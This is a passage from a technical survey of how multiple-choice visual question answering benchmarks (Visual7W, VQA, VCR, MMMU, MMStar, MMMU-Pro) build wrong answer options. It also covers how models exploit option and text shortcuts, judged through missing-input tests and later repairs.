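| Image and options | 42.0 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 35.5 | 25.2 |
| Question and options | 58.0 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 43.9 |
| Image, question and options | 64.6 | 63.7 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
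| People, all inputs | 88.5 | 89.0 | not tested | 85.5 | 82.5 |

On the whole of *VQA*, adding the image raised the score of a network that already had the question and options by 6.6 points with the original options and by 9.3 with the rebuilt ones. Chao and colleagues blame the small gains on the yes-or-no questions, which are 45,478 of the 121,512 in the validation set, or 37%. The only reasonable decoy for "yes" is "no", and both were already on the original lists because they are so common. Adding five decoys that are neither "yes" nor "no" cannot make such a question harder. When Chao and colleagues removed these questions, the image added 9.8 points with the original options and 15.5 with the rebuilt ones.

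With only same-image decoys, the network scored 39.9% on *VQA* from the four options alone, compared with 27.0% on Visual7W. Removing the yes-or-no questions raised the *VQA* score to 42.9%, so they don't fully explain the result. A likelier explanation is that *VQA* has too few questions per image to supply the decoys. It has exactly three (614,163 questions about 204,721 images), so a question can take decoys from at most two others. At least one of its three same-image decoys therefore had to come from the old decoys, which were not neutral. On Visual Genome, which has about 14 questions per image, the network scored 29.1% from the options alone.

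The same weakness probably explains the results on COCOQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions. On its four-option same-image version, the network scored 70.3% from the options alone. This would be expected if many of the decoys were fill-ins from the ten most common answers, which would make a less common correct answer stand out. On COCOQA's full seven-option version, the network scored 60.7% from the image and options, and 75.9% when it also had the question. Chao and colleagues count this as a success because removing any input lowered the score. But the network without the question kept three quarters of the full network's above-chance accuracy, which is a poor result for decoys meant to make the question necessary.

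Chao and colleagues also built a much larger training set, qaVG, from Visual Genome. They trained the network on qaVG and tested it on Visual7W before and after further training on Visual7W. With the original decoys, the network scored 60.5% before the further training, below the 65.7% of a network trained only on Visual7W, and 69.1% after it. With the rebuilt decoys, it scored 58.1% before the further training, already above the 52.0% of the network trained only on Visual7W, and gained only 0.6 points from it. The same procedure produced the rebuilt decoys in both datasets, which made the transfer easier. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of what the network gained from training on the original Visual7W was familiarity with its decoys.

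### Whether the repair changed which models looked best

If a simple network can score well by using shortcuts, a better model has little room to score higher. Chao and colleagues tested this with two more elaborate networks that use attention, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others depending on the question. One was a variant of a spatial memory network. The other, HieCoAtt, also weights the words of the question.

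The results support the idea only modestly. On Visual7W, the spatial memory network led the simple network by 0.2 points with the original decoys and 0.8 with the rebuilt ones, and HieCoAtt trailed in both cases. On VQA, the spatial memory network's lead grew from 1.4 to 3.0 points. The only real change in ranking was on VQA without yes-or-no questions, where HieCoAtt went from 0.8 points behind the simple network to 1.9 ahead.

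Later models showed a similar pattern. Hu, Chao and Sha (2018), in *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering*, trained a stacked attention network, which processes the image in more than one pass before answering. Its best version scored 66.0% on the original Visual7W, close to the 65.7% of Chao and colleagues' simple network. On the rebuilt version, it scored 55.5%, against the simple network's 52.0%. Because the two networks also differ in their image features and training method, Hu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same training method and image-recognition network with and without attention. Attention added 2.5 points on the original Visual7W, 3.0 on the rebuilt one and 4.9 on qaVG. The slightly wider gap on the rebuilt Visual7W is weak evidence alone, but the gap was also wider on qaVG.

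### Decoys that are also correct

A correct answer borrowed from another question may also be right for the new one, a risk that human writers mostly avoid. The WordNet check is meant to catch these cases, but it misses some obvious ones. "Lady" and "woman" score 0.632, below the threshold of 0.9, so "lady" can end up as a decoy for "woman". Lowering the threshold would not help, because any value low enough to reject "lady" would also reject "dog" as a decoy for "cat", a good decoy that scores 0.857. Chao and colleagues suggest other measures of similarity, such as word vectors. Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a later benchmark that also reuses correct answers as decoys, uses adversarial matching to balance the plausibility of decoys against the risk that they are correct.

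Other failures come from the question itself. If a photograph shows both sky and mountains in the distance and the question is about the background, both answers are valid, and comparing the words "sky" and "mountains" will not reveal this.

The human scores give a rough upper limit on how common ambiguous decoys are. On Visual7W, the workers' accuracy fell from 88.4% with the original decoys to 84.1% with the rebuilt ones. Chao and colleagues attribute the drop to having seven options instead of four. If ambiguous decoys caused all of it, and each one made workers wrong half the time on a question they would otherwise get right, about one question in twelve would have an extra ambiguous decoy. That is small next to the 32-point accuracy gap between the workers and the network.

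### Borrowed answers in a 2026 benchmark

Benchmark designers still use the correct answers to some questions as wrong options for others. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests how models respond when video, sound and text contradict each other. Each of its 255 questions requires a model to recognize one of 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar, and then recall a fact about it. Every question has five options: the correct answer, three correct answers to the same question about other objects, and an option to decline to answer.

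These are the extreme case of similar-question decoys, because the question is identical. Every decoy is the right kind of answer and is true of some other object. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that nobody can answer without first recognizing the object. That is plausible for a model that sees only the question, though some answers may still be more likely than others.

They did not check this with a missing-input test. Their experiments replace the video, sound or text with material about a different object but never withhold it. None of the decoys come from the object in the video either, which leaves the gap that Chao and colleagues found when they used only similar-question decoys. A model that recognizes a guitar could pick the option that goes with guitars without reading the question. This matters less here than in a test of visual question answering, since the aim is to find out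 which input a model relies on when the inputs conflict. It would matter to anyone who used the scores to measure how well models understand questions. With nothing replaced, the ten models scored between 85.5% and 96.5% on the synthetic half of the benchmark under direct prompting. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two of these models, both Qwen, accuracy fell by about 25 points.

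## Wrong answers recycled from other questions in Visual Commonsense Reasoning

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a benchmark of about 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 scenes from films. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test whether a model understands a situation, including what the people in it want and what will probably happen next.

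Each question has two stages with four options each. The model first chooses an answer, then receives the correct answer and chooses a rationale, a short text explaining why that answer is right. Random guessing scores 25% on either stage and 6.25% on both together. One question asks why person1 is pointing a gun at person2. The correct answer is that person1 and person3 are robbing a bank that person2 manages. The correct rationale mentions that person3 is waiting beside what looks like a vault.

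Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the questions, correct answers and rationales while looking at a still from the film and reading a description of the clip. They referred to people and objects by numbered tags, such as "person1", that each point to a region of the image. Answers average 7.5 words and rationales 16, and almost every one is unique. Zellers and colleagues took all of the wrong options, about 870,000 answers and as many rationales, from the correct answers and rationales that workers had written for other questions.

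### Giving each answer to three other questions

Adversarial matching uses each correct answer as a decoy for exactly three other questions, so each answer is a target once and a decoy three times. Every option therefore scores 1/(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 under Chao and colleagues' counting rule, and neutrality holds exactly, not just on average. A model could have gained little from counting anyway, because the answers are so varied. The bigger benefit is that the same people wrote the targets and the decoys, all as correct answers, so style should not reveal which is which.

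A good decoy has to suit its new question without also being a correct answer to it. For question *i* and the correct answer to question *j*, Zellers and colleagues compute the weight

*W*(*i*, *j*) = log *R*(*i*, *j*) + λ log(1 − *S*(*i*, *j*))

*R*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated probability that answer *j* is a valid reply to question *i*. It comes from BERT, a language model trained to tell a question's own answer from a random one. *S*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated probability that one of the answers *i* and *j* implies the other, from a network trained on natural language inference. The constant λ sets how heavily similarity counts against a candidate wrong answer.

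Suppose the question is "Why is the man on the platform playing a guitar?" and the target is "He hopes the passengers will give him money." With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, three candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | *R* | *S* | *W* with λ = 0.1 | *W* with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants people to pay him. | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.74 | −0.53 |
| He is bored because his train is late. | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.69 |
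| He has left his umbrella at home. | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −3.91 |

The bored guitarist has the highest weight at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.01 the paraphrase of the target does, and the question could end up with two correct answers. To choose λ, Zellers and colleagues had workers solve 100 questions at each of several values. They settled on 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, values at which people answered correctly about 90% of the time.

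The full procedure is:

1. Split the data by film into 11 parts, so that no answer appears in both training and testing, and split each part into groups of about 3,000 questions.
2. Rewrite the tags in each candidate answer, because the people it mentions are in a different film. A program sometimes copies a tag from the new question or its target, and otherwise picks a random one from the new image.
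3. Compute *W* for every pair of question and answer in the group.
4. Assign one answer to each question, using every answer once, so that the total weight is as large as possible. This is maximum-weight bipartite matching.
5. Repeat until each question has three decoys. In later rounds, *S* is the candidate's highest similarity to any option already on the list.

The groups keep answers containing "he" apart from answers containing "she", since a model could otherwise reject many decoys just because the pronoun did not fit the question. Rewriting the tags sometimes produces nonsense, such as "person1 is kissing person1", but Zellers and colleagues expected the relevance score to favor versions that make sense.

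### Scores with the image or the question missing

Zellers and colleagues compared BERT, given only the text, with their own network, R2C, which combines BERT's text features with image features. All model scores below are percentages on the validation set, with four options per question. In the rationale stage, "question" means the question together with its correct answer. The human scores come from 200 test questions, each answered by majority vote of five workers.

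| Input | Tested | Answers | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | BERT | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Question and options | BERT | 53.8 | 64.1 |
| Image and options | R2C | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| Image, question and options | R2C | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Image, question and options | People | 91.0 | 93.0 |

The options alone were almost useless to BERT. For comparison, Zellers and colleagues ran the same model on four video benchmarks whose writers had made up the wrong answers:

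| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Training questions | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA | 5 | 20% | 122,039 | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| MovieQA | 5 | 20% | 9,848 | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| PororoQA | 5 | 20% | 7,530 | 43.1% | 47.4% |
| TGIFQA | 5 | 20% | 73,179 | 45.8% | 72.5% |
| VCR answers | 4 | 25% | 212,923 | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| VCR answers, small training set | 4 | 25% | 9,848 | 25.5% | 39.9% |

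Without the video, BERT got most of its above-chance accuracy on TVQA from the options alone, whereas on VCR, nearly all of its above-chance accuracy without the image came from adding the question. BERT reached 74% of R2C's above-chance accuracy on answers and 93% on rationales, so the image contributed very little to choosing a rationale. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the similarity penalty makes the four rationales very different from each other, and some will justify the answer better than others.

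The last row shows that much of the blind score depends on training. With 9,848 training questions, BERT scored 39.9%, nearly 14 points lower. A larger training set may teach a model VCR's particular patterns, more about which replies make sense, or both, and the scores do not separate these effects.

R2C's 48.3% accuracy without the question is a sign of the image-only shortcut. The networks that matched wrong answers to questions were not given images, and those answers come from other scenes, much like Chao and colleagues' similar-question decoys. Later models scored higher with part of the input missing. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested three networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. The best known, UNITER, chose the right answer 74.4% of the time with the full input, 59.6% without the image and 59.3%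 without the question. Its accuracy at choosing rationales was 76.9%, 68.6% and 57.2% under the same conditions.

### Targets that repeat the question's words

Neutrality applies to each option on its own, so an option's relation to the question can still give the answer away. In *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Ye and Kovashka (2021) found that the correct answer can repeat words from the question. One question asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The correct answer, that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, repeats both person tags and the word "dress", while the wrong option "She does not approve" repeats none of these. A model can therefore choose the correct answer by matching words.

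Ye and Kovashka counted how many of the question's person and object tags each option repeated. The correct option had the most matches in 67.8% of the answer items and 65.2% of the rationale items. They think this happens because people tend to repeat a question's key words when they answer it fully. A recycled decoy repeats the key words of some other question. The program that rewrites tags probably adds to the imbalance, since it copies the new question's tags only some of the time.

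To test whether models relied on the overlap, Ye and Kovashka edited the validation options in two ways and ran four networks on them without retraining. The first edit replaces each person tag in the correct answer with a pronoun. In the wrong answers, it replaces pronouns and any other person tags with the question's own tag, so "He used the wrong ingredients" becomes "person2 used the wrong ingredients". For questions about one person, this edit covered 16,154 of the 26,534 validation items.

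The second edit hides one word in every option. A trained network called B2T2 selects the word whose removal most reduces its performance. In the target, this is the word that most supports choosing that option, and in a decoy, it is the word that most helps to reject it. B2T2's performance drops more than the other models' because B2T2 selected the hidden words.

| Network | Answers, tags and pronouns swapped | Rationales, tags and pronouns swapped | Answers, one word hidden | Rationales, one word hidden |
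|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 64.5 → 58.5 | 67.8 → 62.0 | 63.8 → 49.8 | 67.2 → 47.0 |
| HGL | 69.8 → 66.1 | 70.8 → 64.5 | 69.4 → 54.5 | 70.6 → 51.6 |
| TAB-VCR | 70.5 → 65.4 | 72.4 → 66.3 | 69.9 → 54.9 | 72.2 → 53.9 |
| B2T2 | 69.9 → 63.3 | 69.1 → 64.9 | 68.5 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 34.7 |

Swapping tags and pronouns lowered the networks' scores by between 3.7 and 6.6 points. On 3,657 questions about groups of people, the drop was at most 3 points. A network that mainly matched tags would have lost far more, because the edit reverses the clue, so that the decoys repeat the question's tag and the target does not.

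The edit also creates a new shortcut. When Ye and Kovashka trained B2T2 on options edited this way, it scored 78.8% on the edited validation items, compared with its 67.0% on the ordinary ones, presumably because it had learned that the option with a pronoun is correct.

Hiding a word had a much larger effect, but the result is harder to interpret. Person tags made up 25.7% of the hidden words, and most of the other common ones also carried little meaning, such as "he", "is" and "a". Ye and Kovashka conclude that the models depended on trivial hints. But B2T2 was given the correct answer when it chose which words to hide, and hiding a word sometimes changes the meaning. One question asks where person2 is going, and a decoy says that person2 is getting into a carriage. Without "carriage", nothing in the text makes that decoy wrong. Ye and Kovashka report no human accuracy on these items.

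The same objection applies to their finding that R2C scored 65.9% when it saw only three selected words of each answer, compared with 63.8% when it saw the full answers. The selection used the label, so the three words help reveal which answer is correct.

### Training with hidden words

Ye and Kovashka's remedy is to hide random words in the options during training, so that a network can't rely on any single one. Hiding 30% of the words throughout lowered B2T2's ordinary accuracy on answers from 68.5% to 64.1%, because it also lost useful information. They therefore start high and reduce the share as training goes on:

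share hidden = initial share × e^(−decay rate × training steps)

The best version began by hiding 30%, with a decay rate of 0.00005 per step. By the end of training, at 50,000 steps, it was hiding about 2.5% (0.30 × e^(−2.5)).

With this schedule, called curriculum masking, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.9% on ordinary answer items and from 63.3% to 65.9% on items with swapped tags and pronouns. The gap shrank only from 5.2 points to 4.0, so the network remained nearly as sensitive to the swap as before. Accuracy with one word hidden rose much more, from 37.0% to 54.5%. Part of that gain must come from familiarity with hidden words, since hiding a constant 5% of words during training already raised accuracy to 48.8%.

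### Decoys that ignore the picture

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, extended the overlap count from tags to all words and to phrases of up to three words. The target shared more of these words and phrases with the question than any decoy in 66.3% of VCR's answer items, and a decoy shared the most in 29.2%. When they compared the options with the names of objects in the image instead, the shares were 42.8% and 40.2%, so overlap with the image hardly favors the target.

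A rule that picks the option with the most matches to the question therefore scores 66.3% without training. R2C scores 63.8% with the image, and BERT scores 53.8% from the same text the rule uses. A trained network should be able to learn to count matches, so the gap between the rule and BERT probably comes from how the two teams prepared the text. For instance, Zellers and colleagues replaced the person tags with gender-neutral names before giving the text to BERT.

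Wang and colleagues also describe a second bias, which involves only the options. Using a standard text-similarity model, they found that targets were on average less similar in meaning to their decoys (0.31) than the decoys were to each other (0.36). A target's average similarity to the 1,000th closest answer elsewhere in the dataset was 0.34, so a typical target had at least 1,000 closer matches than its average decoy. In a sample of 100 items, annotators found an average of 1.14 words or phrases unrelated to the scene in each decoy and 0.18 in each target.

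They blame adversarial matching for penalizing similarity and for having no access to the image. The lack of image access is the more convincing explanation for the answers. With λ = 0.1, even a similarity of 0.99 lowers the weight by only 0.46, as much as a 37% cut in relevance would. Without the image, the relevance network has almost no information for judging answers to a question like "What's going to happen next?", so nearly any event fits.

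To show that a model can use this bias, Wang and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the options alone. It chose the right answer 51.8% of the time, which conflicts with the 27.6% that Zellers and colleagues reported for BERT. RoBERTa may have scored higher because it could compare the options. Recycling keeps a model that judges each option separately from exploiting this bias, but the right answer can still stand out from the others in its list. The tags may also have helped, because a program rewrote them in the wrong answers but not in the right ones. Wang and colleagues also reported fairly high accuracy without the image (67.2%) and without the question (59.3%).

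### Synthetic decoys and edited images

In their fix, Wang and colleagues also match candidate answers to the image. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, compares each candidate with every object in the scene, and the best match counts toward the candidate's relevance. ChatGPT then rewrites the top candidates into three decoys. Its prompt includes a caption, a list of objects, the words the correct answer shares with the question and image, and five human-written examples. They instruct ChatGPT to write decoys that overlap with the question about as much as the correct answer does, suit the scene, differ from each other and are not accidentally correct.

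Wang and colleagues also edit the images. In the railway example, "a bicycle" is still the correct answer to "What is leaning against the bench?" after they remove the suitcase from the photograph, but the question has no correct answer if they remove the bicycle. Earlier methods covered objects with blank boxes, which a model can easily notice. Wang and colleagues instead use a network that fills the gap with plausible background, first in one piece and then again in smaller blocks.

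An image without the bicycle has no correct option, so it can't serve as an ordinary training example. Wang and colleagues turn the task around: given the question and its answer, the network has to tell a valid image from an invalid one. The training adds this term to the usual loss:

−log( e^(*a*/τ) / (e^(*a*/τ) + e^(*b*/τ)) )

Here *a* is the similarity between the network's representations of the original item and a valid variant, *b* is the same for an invalid variant, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when *a* is much larger than *b*. A matching term does the same for valid and invalid answers.

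To test the result, they built two harder sets from VCR's validation items. The filtered set has about 2,700 items that their three missing-input models could not answer with any confidence and whose correct and wrong answers overlap with the question about equally. The synthetic set adds rewritten answers and edited images, checked by people, for about 11,000 items in all. The table gives accuracy at choosing the answer from four options, before and after the new training.

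| Tested | VCR validation | Filtered set | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching rule | 66.3 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| VL-BERT | 75.5 → 77.3 | 72.8 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 73.7 |
| UNITER | 76.7 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 77.4 | 72.5 → 74.7 |
| VILLA | 78.3 → 79.0 | 76.7 → 77.9 | 74.1 → 75.4 |

The training helped every network, and it helped more on the harder sets. Even without it, the networks scored only 4 or 5 points lower on the synthetic set than on the original items, while the rule scored 22 points lower. The networks were evidently doing something other than counting matches on most questions.

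Much of the problem remained with the new decoys. When Wang and colleagues retrained their missing-input models on the repaired data, the answer-only score fell from 51.8% to 46.5%, still far above the 25% chance level. The question-only score fell from 67.2% to 62.0%, and the image-only score from 59.3% to 56.4%.

Zou, Jia and Bao (2025) later tried to remove the overlap in *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* by dropping every item whose question and target share words. They also balanced how often particular words appear in the targets. Five older VCR networks then chose the right answer only 30.3% to 40.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% to 72.2% on the original validation set. Most of that drop probably comes from the smaller training set, which had 10,000 items instead of 212,923. In a separate comparison, R2C scored only 36.9% even on items that do share words, against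 31.3% on items that don't.

All of these networks were trained on VCR's own questions. More recent work often prompts general models instead, as *MMCOMET* (2026) does with Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 to test whether a store of commonsense facts improves their answers. Prompted models are less likely to have learned the patterns in VCR's wrong options. They can still use the overlap shortcut, because choosing the option that repeats the question's words requires no training on VCR.

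### Choosing a rationale without the question

The rationale stage has a similar overlap shortcut, because the model receives the correct answer along with the question. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the question and left the image, the correct answer and the four rationales. Accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.3% for R2C, from 70.6% to 69.8% for HGL and from 70.5% to 70.4% for a third network, CCN.

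Li and colleagues attribute this to words that the correct answer and the correct rationale share. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to a network's output. The median share of attention given to the answer rather than the question was between 72% and 86% in the three networks. Answers are only slightly longer than questions, so length doesn't explain the difference.

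The result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because an answer often implies its question. Anyone who reads that person1 and person3 are robbing a bank can look for the supporting rationale without knowing that the question was about a gun. The test shows that the question adds almost nothing once the answer is given, but that would also be true of many sound explanations. With both the question and the answer removed, R2C's accuracy was 43.5%, so it did depend heavily on the two together.

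Removing the image is a more relevant test of whether the rationale stage requires visual reasoning, and it gives stronger evidence. BERT chose the right rationale 64.1% of the time with no image, 3.1 points below R2C, which uses the image. Without the image, UNITER, a much better model, lost 8.3 points on rationales and 14.8 on answers. The rationale stage, which Zellers and colleagues added to check a model's reasons, thus depended less on the image than the answer stage did.

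## Filtering and rewriting questions in MMMU, MMStar and MMMU-Pro

BERT reached its blind score on VCR only after training on the benchmark's own questions. Current vision-language models don't need that training, because each includes a large language model that has already learned from a great deal of general text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers for the language model to use. Without the picture, the language model can still use general knowledge to rule out decoys.

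Benchmarks that test knowledge as well as vision are especially vulnerable to these shortcuts. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. One question asks for the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria, as shown in a figure. The four options list the stages in different orders, only one of which is standard. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image but still picked the correct order.

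*DatBench* gives other examples of questions that models answer without the image. Some need only general knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito's development has. One asks for the color of a toilet, which is usually white, and another asks how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, which requires only arithmetic.

### Blind scores on six benchmarks in 2024

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 text-only language models and 16 vision-language models on six popular benchmarks. MMBench and SEED-Bench mostly use natural images, while the other four draw on science, mathematics and college courses. The table gives the scores of GPT-4V, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, and the share of its above-chance accuracy that it kept without the image.

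| Benchmark | Chance level | GPT-4V without the image | GPT-4V with the image | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 73% |
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 77% |
| AI2D | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 75% |
| MathVista | 17.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 28% |
| MMBench | 0.0% | 17.6% | 69.6% | 25% |
| SEED-Bench | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 9% |

Random guessing scores close to zero on MMBench, probably because its designers present each question several times with the options in different positions and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. A random guesser would answer a four-option question correctly all four times with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%.

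On MMMU, ScienceQA and AI2D, GPT-4V kept about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy without the image. The gap between the two Gemini models of the time was even smaller on MMMU, where the text-only Gemini Pro scored 42.9% and Gemini Pro Vision scored 44.4% with the images. Chen and colleagues also counted the questions that at least six of eight large text-only models answered correctly, which made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D. Luck cannot explain this result, because six or more of eight independent guessers would be right on only 0.4% of four-option questions.

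Some of these questions are badly worded, so they can be answered without the image. One shows a map and asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and Chen and colleagues suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead. Another asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle", which includes the answer. Models also correctly answer some questions whose wording does require the image. For one of these, 16 of the 22 text-only models gave the right answer, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the question and its answer were in the models' training data.

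They suspect that training on images and text exposed models to more of the benchmark questions. They measure this as multi-modal leakage, which is a vision-language model's score without images minus the score of its underlying language model, or zero if the difference is negative. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%, a leakage of 17.9 points.

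That figure probably overstates how much Sphinx-X-MoE had memorized. Text-only models often refuse to answer a question about a missing image, or answer in a format that the scoring program doesn't recognize, and training on image questions fixes both problems. To help separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also tested Mixtral with two worked examples before each question. The examples raised its MMMU score from 25.7% to 35.1% without any training, so refusals and formatting could account for about half of the 17.9 points. They also reduced Sphinx-X-MoE's average lead over Mixtral across all six benchmarks from 14.2 points to 5.0.

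The vision-blind gap also needs careful interpretation. It averaged 50.1 points on MMBench and 5.8 on MMMU across the 16 vision-language models. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the models' training data resembled each benchmark. But the gap would also be narrower if models could answer more of the questions without the images, or if more of the questions were too hard even with the images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 29.9% on MMMU without the images and 34.4% with them, so it solved few of the questions either way.

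### How MMStar's 1,500 questions were selected

Chen and colleagues built MMStar from questions in these six benchmarks that seemed to need the image. They gave all 22,401 questions to eight text-only models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open models with 20 billion parameters or more) and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then checked that each question depended on the image and chose 1,500 of varying difficulty, 250 for each of six skills. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), which uses MMStar, reports that 424 of the 1,500 came from SEED-Bench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA.

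The filter discards many good questions. If all eight models guess independently on a four-option question, three or more of them will be right 32% of the time, so the filter would remove roughly a third of the questions that no model can answer without the image. Chen and colleagues could accept this loss because they had 22,401 questions to choose from.

On MMStar, the 22 text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, against a chance level of 24.6%, and Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the questions require the image. Low scores are unsurprising for the eight models used for filtering, since the questions were selected because those models failed on them. The other 14 models are better evidence, and none of them scored more than 1.8 points above chance. However, they were all smaller than the filtering models, and several scored far below chance because they often refused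 to answer.

Other results suggest that MMStar requires more vision than its source benchmarks. The vision-blind gap averaged 20.0 points, against 5.8 on MMMU. GPT-4V scored 46.1% with low-resolution images and 57.1% with high-resolution ones, the best result of the 16 models. Sharper images should not help with questions that a model can answer blind. Brown and colleagues' text-only model also gained relatively little from training on MMStar's text. But the eight filtering models never saw an image, so the filter could not remove questions that a model can answer from the image and options alone.

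Researchers still use MMStar and MMMU. *PEAR* (October 2026), a paper on training vision-language models, reports accuracy on both and describes MMStar as emphasizing questions that need real visual content.

### Three changes from MMMU to MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues revised MMMU in three steps, each aimed at a different weakness:

1. They gave the questions to four text-only models without the images: Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B. Each model had ten attempts at every question, and had to answer even if it said that it needed the image. A question counted as answerable for a model that was right more than five times. Yue and colleagues removed every question that at least three of the four models could answer, then sampled 60 questions from each of the 30 subjects, 1,800 in all.
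2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra decoys, Claude 3.5 rejected irrelevant or illogical ones, and people reviewed the rest in two rounds. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. They made a second version of every question by photographing it or taking a screenshot of it on a display, with varied backgrounds and fonts. The model receives only this picture, with no separate text.

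The filter in the first step is much more lenient than MMStar's. Someone guessing at random among four options would be right more than five times in ten only 2% of the time, so the filter removes few questions by luck. But it keeps a question that two of the four models answer correctly every time.

The scores below are percentages from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all those listed. Yue and colleagues tested each model with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning, and reported the better score.

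| Tested | MMMU validation set | Filtered, 4 options | Filtered, up to 10 options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
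| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |

Filtering lowered these models' scores by 4 to 5 points. This is only a rough measure of the filter's effect, because the first two columns cover mostly different questions. Only 577 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions come from the MMMU validation set.

The extra options had the largest effect on most models. GPT-4o's score fell by 10.7 points, from 64.7% to 54.0%. Under the simple model of guessing, 64.7% with a chance level of 24.9% means that GPT-4o solved 53.0% of the questions, which would give a score of 59.0% at a chance level of 12.8%. So 5.7 of the 10.7 points reflect fewer lucky guesses, and the other 5.0 come from new decoys that attracted the model. Yue and colleagues found that models often pick the closest option instead of working out a definite answer. This leads to more errors when ten options include several close ones.

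Putting the question inside the image lowered GPT-4o's score by another 4.3 points, LLaVA-OneVision-72B's by 14.0 and VILA-1.5-40B's by 21.8, which left VILA-1.5-40B barely above chance. Reading the text was not the main difficulty for the better models. GPT-4o could copy out the text of the questions with 92.3% accuracy, and asking it to do so before answering changed its score by only 0.3 points. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied the text with 87.8% accuracy but scored half as high as GPT-4o.

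Putting the question and options in a screenshot or photo makes the test more realistic, since people do send screenshots of questions, but it does little about shortcuts. A model that can read the options in a photo can still use general knowledge to rule out wrong ones, just as it would with typed options. The filter and the reviewers' removal of unrelated questions are what make the image more necessary.

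Yue and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMMU-Pro at 73.0% to 85.4% without testing anyone on it. They used the records of the 90 experts who had taken the original MMMU, assuming that an answer with a written-out solution would stay the same with ten options and that any other answer was a guess. The estimate therefore cannot show whether some of the added decoys are also correct, which is the main risk of adding them.

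### Writing decoys by type of error

For MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o wrote extra decoys and people checked them. Zhang and colleagues automated more of the work with AutoConverter, a system that takes an image, a question and its correct answer and writes three decoys. GPT-4o plays every role in it:

1. Five proposers each write decoys based on one type of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or a bias in the question.
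2. A reviewer comments on how plausible each decoy is. The proposers revise their decoys and drop any that are too close to the correct answer.
3. A selector picks the three hardest.
4. An evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how likely it is that the question has only one correct answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the decoys, up to three times.

One question shows a triangle inside a circle, with one side as the diameter and the other two sides 8 and 15 inches long, and asks for the radius. The answer is 8.5. AutoConverter's decoys are 23 (the sum of the two sides), 17 (the diameter) and 9.5 (17 divided by 2 incorrectly). The original decoys were 7.5, 8 and 17, only one of which matches an obvious mistake.

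Zhang and colleagues compared the result with other decoys for the same four-option MMMU questions. The accuracy column shows the average for four small models: PaliGemma-3B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Decoys | Evaluator's rating (1 to 5) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with one simple prompt | 4.59 | 46.0% |
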